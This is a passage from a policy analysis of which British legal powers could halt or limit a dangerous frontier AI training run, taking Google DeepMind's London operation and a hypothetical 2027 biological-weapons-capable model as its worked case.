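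*Fair dealing* means treating users fairly and dealing with them on reasonable terms. The CMA might argue that it is unfair to give people an AI feature that exposes them to fraud. The argument would be much weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the victims would not be harmed as users of Google search. The CMA would also struggle to find a type of requirement that let it stop the model's release.

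The *open choices* objective is to let people choose freely and easily between services. It could support a rule letting users switch off AI features in search. That would protect people who distrust the answers, but it would leave the model just as capable.

These aims, even combined, would not support a ban on a training run on the grounds that the resulting model might be dangerous. The CMA's work may encourage faster development, because its purpose is to help other companies compete with Google. The CMA listed better AI services among the expected benefits of the publisher requirement. When it assessed the costs to Google, it considered the risk of slower innovation, which a minister worried about the pace of AI research might see as a benefit.

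### Mergers and partnerships

The CMA can also review mergers under the Enterprise Act 2002 to decide whether they would substantially reduce competition. This is separate from the national security screening of acquisitions. Since January 2025 the CMA has had jurisdiction if the target's UK turnover is more than £100 million, or if the companies meet one of the market share tests. As under national security law, acquiring material influence over a company is enough for a review.

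It has looked at several partnerships between large technology companies and AI labs:

| Deal | Decision | Did the CMA have jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology | September 2024 | Yes, because the team and its know-how counted as a business |
| Amazon invested in Anthropic | September 2024 | No, because Anthropic's British turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small |
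| Google invested in Anthropic | November 2024 | No, because Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing | March 2025 | No, because Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 and had not since gained a higher level of control |

The Inflection decision is the most useful precedent. The CMA looked at what Microsoft had gained in practice, even though Microsoft had not bought Inflection. A company therefore cannot avoid a review by hiring a lab's researchers instead of buying its shares. The CMA still cleared the deal, because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

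The process can be slow when control is unclear. In the OpenAI case, the CMA asked for comments in December 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, and took almost 15 months to decide that it had no jurisdiction. The CMA's findings on Anthropic apply only to the investments it examined. It could reach a different finding on a new investment if that investment brought more influence or if Anthropic's British sales had passed the threshold.

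During a merger review, the CMA can make a hold-separate order, formally called an initial enforcement order. This can stop two companies from combining their businesses, moving staff or sharing confidential information, and the CMA can require them to reverse steps they have already taken. In an AI case, the order could prevent a buyer from taking a lab's weights or merging the two research teams. It would be much less useful for stopping research, because these orders normally require the target to carry on its business with enough money and staff to compete. An order protecting a lab might therefore require the buyer to let a planned training run go ahead.

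The one way ministers can bring wider concerns into a merger case is to intervene on public interest grounds set out in the Enterprise Act, such as media plurality and financial stability. They can add a new ground if Parliament approves, as they did with financial stability during the 2008 banking crisis and public health emergencies in 2020. They could add AI safety in the same way, then block a merger or attach conditions to it on that ground. Like the national security powers, this power could not be used against a lab that had made no deal.

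## Applying the powers to Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's corporate structure could make it hard for Britain to control, even though its London headquarters should make it the easiest frontier lab to control. Its main British company owns hardly any computers, employs nobody directly and does research for the rest of the Google group. An official could serve a valid order on that company and still fail to reach the people and machines that produce Google's models.

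### The company in London

Google changed DeepMind's board as soon as it bought the company in January 2014. According to DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014), the founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman resigned as directors on 24 January, and three new directors took over that day. One of the new directors, Kenneth Yi, was still on the board in July 2025.

The company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, belongs to another British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited. Above them are Google LLC, the American company that provides most of Google's services, and Alphabet, which owns the whole group. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 give the company's turnover as £1,325 million. It earned this by doing research for other companies in the group, which pay it a fee that includes a profit margin. The company has only two directors, and neither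 is Hassabis or anyone else who publicly leads the lab.

Other Alphabet companies employ DeepMind's researchers. In 2024 they charged the British company £1,012 million for staff and related costs. DeepMind does not name these employers in its accounts or say how many people work in London. Google's main UK company, which had 7,029 staff in 2024 according to City AM, may employ many of them. Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind* puts the lab's worldwide staff at about 6,000 in 2025, with research centres in Britain, the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland. An official would have to find out who employs the London staff before drafting an order about their work.

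The London staff do not train Gemini, Google's family of frontier models, on machines in their offices. The British company's computing equipment had a book value of nil at the end of 2024, and the company used 7.4 gigawatt-hours of electricity and heat that year, an average of about 0.84 megawatts. A 50-megawatt training site would use as much in six days.

### Who owns the models and where Google trains them

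Google has not said which of its companies owns the Gemini weights, but the evidence suggests that an American one does. A customer that pays for contract research usually owns the results, although the agreements between Google's companies are not public. DeepMind's 2019 accounts record that the British company transferred intellectual property to another company in the group on 31 October that year. The transfer may have covered little more than medical software, because City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses* connects it with Google's takeover of DeepMind's health business.

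The British company still co-owns some new inventions. IPqwery's *DeepMind Technologies Limited* lists it and an American company, GDM Holding LLC, as co-owners of a patent application from June 2025 for a method of training models. But a patent protects the method, and a different company can own the weights produced with it.

The National Security and Investment Act reaches back only to 12 November 2020, so the transfer of intellectual property is too old for it to cover. The last change of control over the British company is also too old. CompTrack's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* dates that change to 4 November 2019, although a reorganisation higher up the group might not appear there.

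That leaves the merger with Google Brain in April 2023, which is recent enough to call in if it moved assets between companies. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told staff that two teams were joining to form a single unit. According to DeepMind, the merger "had no impact on the operations of the company". This makes it less likely that the British company gave up models or code in 2023, but officials would have to read the contracts to be sure.

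Google has also revealed little about where it trains its models. It reported training the largest of the first Gemini models, and later Gemini 2.5, on its own chips in several data centres, but did not name the sites or countries. Google has a British data centre at Waltham Cross, but has not said whether it trains models there.

People in Britain who use Google's consumer services normally have a contract with Google LLC, so the American company itself does business in Britain. KBR, Inc. did not, which is partly why the Serious Fraud Office could not demand its documents. Google LLC would therefore find it harder to argue that a suitably worded British order did not apply to it.

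### Who runs the lab

Until August 2026, a minister could meet the person in charge of Google's frontier models, Demis Hassabis, in London. That month he stopped running Google DeepMind day to day. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced that Hassabis would become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and would advise the lab's leaders from its new London offices. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini development and frontier research, reporting to Pichai.

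Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important AI coding project, had moved there too. Researchers had worked on two continents since the merger with Google Brain, which people familiar with the matter said had complicated decisions. Google says London is still an important hub.

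Training runs directed by London staff are therefore becoming less typical of Google DeepMind. The example below still assumes one, because British law is most likely to work in that case. If staff in California directed the run, the orders aimed at London would achieve even less.

### A dangerous training run in 2027

Suppose Google starts a 90-day training run on 1 February 2027, using its own chips in the United States. A team in London chooses the data, watches the results and decides when to adjust the run. On 1 March a member of the team gives officials test results suggesting that the finished model could help people make biological weapons. The run will finish on 1 May, so the officials have 61 days to act.

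The dates in the table are the best case for the government, in which officials already have the evidence they need, lawyers draft quickly and no court intervenes. The last two rows concern the work of the London staff.

| Power | Is the test met? | Who would receive the order | Earliest day | What would continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by AISI | None to meet, as AISI can only ask | Google | 1 March, if Google agrees | The run, unless Google chooses to pause it |
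| NSI Act | Probably not, because training is not an acquisition | The British company and Google LLC | About 8 March, by interim order | Training with code that Google LLC already has |
| Direction under the Cyber Bill | Only if the model threatens the systems behind Google's search or cloud services | Google, as the provider of those services | A few days after the power takes effect | Training on machines that pose no such threat |
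| Electricity | No, because the chips use no British power | Nobody | None | The whole run |
| Telecommunications (section 132) | Doubtful, because cutting off the London offices would not remove the danger | Network companies serving the offices, through Ofcom | 1 March | The whole run, under staff abroad |
| Data protection | Only if the training breaks data protection law | The company that decides how to use the data, possibly Google LLC | 4 March | Training without the affected data |
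| Online safety | No, because Google has not released the model | Google LLC, after release | After 1 May | The whole run |
| Competition | No, because the danger is not one the CMA's rules can address | Google | About 5 July, at the speed of the CMA's first rule | The whole run |
| Export controls | Not under the current lists, but ministers could add to them | Google's British companies and their staff | About 29 March | Training by staff abroad |
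| Health and safety notice | Doubtful, because any injury would depend on later events | Whoever controls the London team's work | 1 March | Training by staff abroad |

The Information Commission could make the quickest order that binds Google LLC itself, but only if it found a breach. It could start from its two-year programme, after which ten developers, including Google, changed their practices or promised to. If Google had promised to remove certain data and then used them in this run, the Commission could order Google to stop until it had removed the data.

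The NSI Act might apply if the London team was still sending new code to California. Suppose the team invents a better training method and the British company licenses it to Google LLC. Google LLC would gain a right to use the method, which could be a trigger event even though both companies belong to Alphabet. Ministers could argue that the transfer creates a national security risk because the method would make the model more capable. An interim order could then stop the London team from handing over the method.

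Google would probably answer that no new agreement exists. If the group's research contracts already give Google LLC everything the London team invents, Google LLC may own each method from the start and acquire nothing later. Officials would need to see those contracts before relying on their argument. Even if they were right, the American staff could finish the run with the older method.

The Cyber Bill might also apply to Google, because its search engine and cloud business would both make it a regulated person. If the model got into the systems behind Google Cloud, a minister might be able to direct Google to isolate the model. Whether the direction could cover machines in the United States would depend on the final wording of the Act.

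Orders that keep the London team from working would delay the run less than expected, since software does most of the routine work. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, it recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days, but engineers had to make a significant manual repair only three times. The London team might matter more if something unexpected happened, such as a sudden fall in the model's performance, but by then Google would probably have found a replacement team in California.

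### Export controls on the London team's help

The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers restrict technology that leaves Britain, including files sent by email. It also covers *technical assistance*, meaning services that help people abroad to develop, produce or use goods or technology. A London engineer who tells colleagues in California how to fix a training run is providing something very close to technical assistance.

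Ministers can also use the Act without finding a takeover or a breach of the law. They can impose controls to prevent harms including terrorism, serious crime and damage to national security, so the danger of biological weapons is a proper reason for an order.

The current export control lists do not appear to include AI weights or help with training a general-purpose model. They cover some advanced chips, some quantum computers (since April 2024), and software specially designed to create or deliver certain hacking tools. A general-purpose model would probably fall outside that software entry, even if it was good at hacking. If ministers added an AI entry, they would also have to exclude it from the general licence that lets exporters send most listed civilian technology to the United States, or the entry might not restrict exports there.

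Officials can control the export of unlisted technology by telling the exporter that it is, or may be, intended for use in weapons of mass destruction. This *end-use control* can take effect immediately. It would work if the London team was about to send a model to a laboratory that was secretly making a weapon, but it would be poorly suited to a transfer to colleagues who intended to sell a chatbot, even if a criminal might later misuse it.

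Ministers would therefore need a new control order. It could require a licence before anyone in Britain sends training code abroad or helps with a training run above a certain size. Such an order can normally take effect without a vote, though either House can annul it. Governments usually leave 21 days between laying one before Parliament and bringing it into force. If ministers laid the order on 8 March, it would bind the London team from 29 March, with 33 days of the run left.

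A general order would avoid singling out Google, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also have staff in London, but it would also affect a lot of harmless work. Officials would need enough technical knowledge to decide licence applications quickly, or they might stop a British engineer from fixing a security flaw in an American model.

Google could also rely on section 8, which protects communication "in the ordinary course of scientific research" and the publication of information. Ministers can interfere with these freedoms only as far as necessary. They could argue that sending secret code to a commercial training team is not ordinary scientific research. That argument would be weaker against a researcher who wanted to publish a paper, and if the paper were published, Google could read the same method there.

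Britain does not appear to have ever applied export controls to a general-purpose AI model, but the United States has. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule requiring licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic, which then disabled two models for everyone. Such an American order can affect a model worldwide because the lab, its staff and its weights are in the United States, whereas a British order would reach only part of Google's team.

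### Stopping work as a danger to health

Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector can issue a *prohibition notice* to stop work that involves "a risk of serious personal injury". The inspector does not have to prove a breach of the law or go to court first, and the notice can take effect immediately. The Act protects members of the public as well as workers. In a 1993 case about bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling system, the Court of Appeal decided that a possible danger to people outside was enough for a conviction, even if nobody had breathed the bacteria in.

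An inspector might use this reasoning to stop the London team from directing the run until Google showed that it could control the danger. Google would reply that typing instructions in an office injures nobody, and that harm would follow only if somebody finished the model, released it or let a thief take it, and a criminal then used it to make a weapon. The House of Lords decided in 2008 that the Act does not concern trivial or fanciful risks. The inspector would need strong evidence, probably from AISI, that the danger was real and came from the team's work.

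Ministers cannot tell an inspector to issue a notice. Local councils usually enforce the Act in offices, so the decision might begin with an inspector from Camden council, who would have more experience with ordinary office hazards than with frontier AI models. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, has more scientists and experience with dangerous microbes, but it would still need help judging what an AI model could do.

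Google could appeal to an employment tribunal within 21 days, but the notice would stay in force unless the tribunal suspended it. Anyone who disobeyed the notice could face an unlimited fine or up to two years in prison. The Act generally applies only in Great Britain, so the notice could stop work in London but not in the American data centre.

No inspector appears to have used a prohibition notice against the training of an AI model. The power would be much easier to use if an AI system was controlling dangerous equipment. In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain, which it hoped to open in 2026. If a model there was controlling a robot that was mixing chemicals that might explode, an inspector could stop the robot the same day, but Google could carry on training the model.

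### Complying, suing or moving the work

Alphabet might comply with an order that placed only a small burden on it. Removing one dataset or pausing for a week of tests would do the company less harm than a public argument about biological weapons. Google has already let AISI test its models before release, including Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 Argon. It would probably accept a short pause more readily if officials shared the test results and told it what would end the pause.

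A permanent ban would give Google good reason to go to court. It would argue that ministers had used a power for the wrong purpose and had singled out one lab for a danger that other labs also posed. Its lawyers could ask a judge within days to suspend the order. If they succeeded, the training run might finish before the full hearing. If they failed, Google could pursue the case while its American staff continued the training.

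Google could transfer the work more easily than it could relocate its researchers. It could give its staff in California control of the run almost immediately, because many of them already work on Gemini. London researchers might need months to obtain visas and sell their homes, and some would rather change jobs than move.

If Alphabet closed its London offices to avoid a British order, it might lose researchers it could not easily replace, because they would have plenty of other job offers. Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) reports that OpenAI's British company doubled its average headcount from 55 to 110 in 2025. It spent £258 million on these staff, or about £2.3 million each, although most of this was in shares and the best-paid researchers probably raised the average. David Silver, one of DeepMind's best-known researchers, left in 2026 to start Ineffable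 Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion.

This gives ministers some influence, but less than it would have in 2020, when more of the lab's leaders were in London. Repeated orders might also persuade Google to hire new researchers outside Britain. Britain would then have fewer people to question and fewer whistleblowers when the next dangerous training run began.

### Withholding models from Britain

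Alphabet could also keep its newest model off the British market. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* tries to measure how often labs do this. It compares dates across markets for 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and uses public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
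|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, compared with the United States | 11 per cent | 7 per cent |
| The same figure for Meta alone | About 26 per cent | About 15 per cent |
| Longest wait for the leading model of the time | 71 days, for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

The researchers attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The total of 68 seems to count the EU and the UK separately, because 11 per cent and 7 per cent of 375 come to about 67. Data protection was the most common regulatory problem, especially when companies wanted to train on personal data. Models that handled pictures, sound or live video had more difficulties than text models.

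The most reassuring result for a minister is that Britain never had to wait for the model ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Delays also became less common over time, and the study found none among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. Some earlier delays were short. Fortune (2025) complained in January 2025 that Britain and the EU could not use Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but OpenAI launched it in both at the end of February.

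The causes are less certain than the dates, because a company may blame regulation in public when its product is not ready, or keep quiet about a legal problem. The study describes its attributions as tentative and has not gone through formal peer review. It also measures reactions to ordinary regulation, since no British official had ordered a lab to stop a training run. A lab that will wait a month to answer questions about data might react differently to an order to abandon a model that cost billions of pounds.

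In early 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted backups. Apple instead stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British customers. It continued to sell iPhones in Britain, so it kept most of its business there while making the order politically damaging for the government. Google could similarly withhold a new Gemini model from Britain while keeping its search engine and older models available there.

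That would protect Britain from some misuse of the new model, and officials might even welcome it. But Britain would still be exposed to weapons designed abroad with the model, and British companies would be left with the older security tools that Smith worries about. She also writes that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. She evidently treats Google DeepMind as American, which is fair given who controls its products.

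### Pressure from Washington

Alphabet could ask the American government for help. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies, and named Britain's digital services tax as a possible target. In December his administration suspended a technology agreement it had signed with Britain three months earlier. American officials were reportedly unhappy about the tax and British food standards, among other things.

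American pressure had a clearer effect in the Apple case. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand after months of talks. The retreat may have been partial, because by October the Home Office had reportedly issued a new order covering only British users.

Ministers sometimes hold back even when no one has threatened them. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported in 2025 that they had postponed their AI bill and were reluctant to discourage investment, particularly by American companies. The bill would have required labs to submit their models to AISI for testing. The report is evidence that ministers worried about the American reaction, but it doesn't show that Washington had told them to stop.

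But Britain has gone ahead with other rules. The CMA imposed its publisher requirement on Google in June 2026, and the government tabled the AI agent clause in October, while also trying to protect AISI's access to American models. A narrow order backed by published evidence would be easier to defend in Washington than one based on a general claim that American AI is dangerous.

The American government might not side with Google. It has its own reasons to fear a model that helps people make biological weapons, and it showed in June 2026 that it was willing to restrict an American lab. It also has jurisdiction over Google LLC and the data centre. In the 2027 example, British officials should contact Washington on 1 March, because an American order could shut down the chips while a British order still affected only the London staff.

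### What Britain can offer or refuse

The British market matters to Google, but not enough to decide the future of its frontier research. Google's main UK company had a turnover of nearly £3 billion in its latest reported year, according to City AM, or about 1 per cent of Alphabet's worldwide revenue for 2024. That figure may understate what Google earns from British customers, because other companies in the group also sell to them. Shutting Google out of Britain would hurt the company, but it would also disrupt the many British businesses that advertise through its search engine.

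The government is also a Google customer. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million cloud contract with the company. Google planned to spend as much as $205 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to The Straits Times, so the contract was worth less than 0.3 per cent of that. Google might value the public endorsement more than the money, especially when it is trying to sell its services to other governments.

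Google DeepMind and the UK government agreed to a partnership in December 2025. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government focused on science*, describes plans to use AI in research on clean energy and new materials and to give British scientists priority access to some of Google's AI tools. Google also agreed to develop a version of Gemini for schools and a system to reduce government paperwork. Cancelling these projects would deprive Google of a chance to demonstrate its AI, but it would also deprive scientists and teachers of the tools.

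Ministers cannot simply cancel a contract to punish Google for research it does elsewhere. A court might find that purpose improper, as the High Court did when Blackpool council refused a tenancy to a law firm because of the claims it had brought for its clients. Ministers have more freedom before they sign a contract. A new agreement could require Google to tell AISI before starting a very large training run, let AISI test the partly trained model, and pause if scientists from both sides agreed that a specified danger had appeared.

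Google could make that promise for its work in California as well as London, because the presumption that British statutes apply only within the UK does not restrict contracts. The conditions would need to be relevant to what the government was buying, so they would suit a contract for Gemini in schools better than one for file storage. If Google broke its promise, Britain could end the contract or claim compensation, but a British court would be unlikely to order work at the American data centre to stop.
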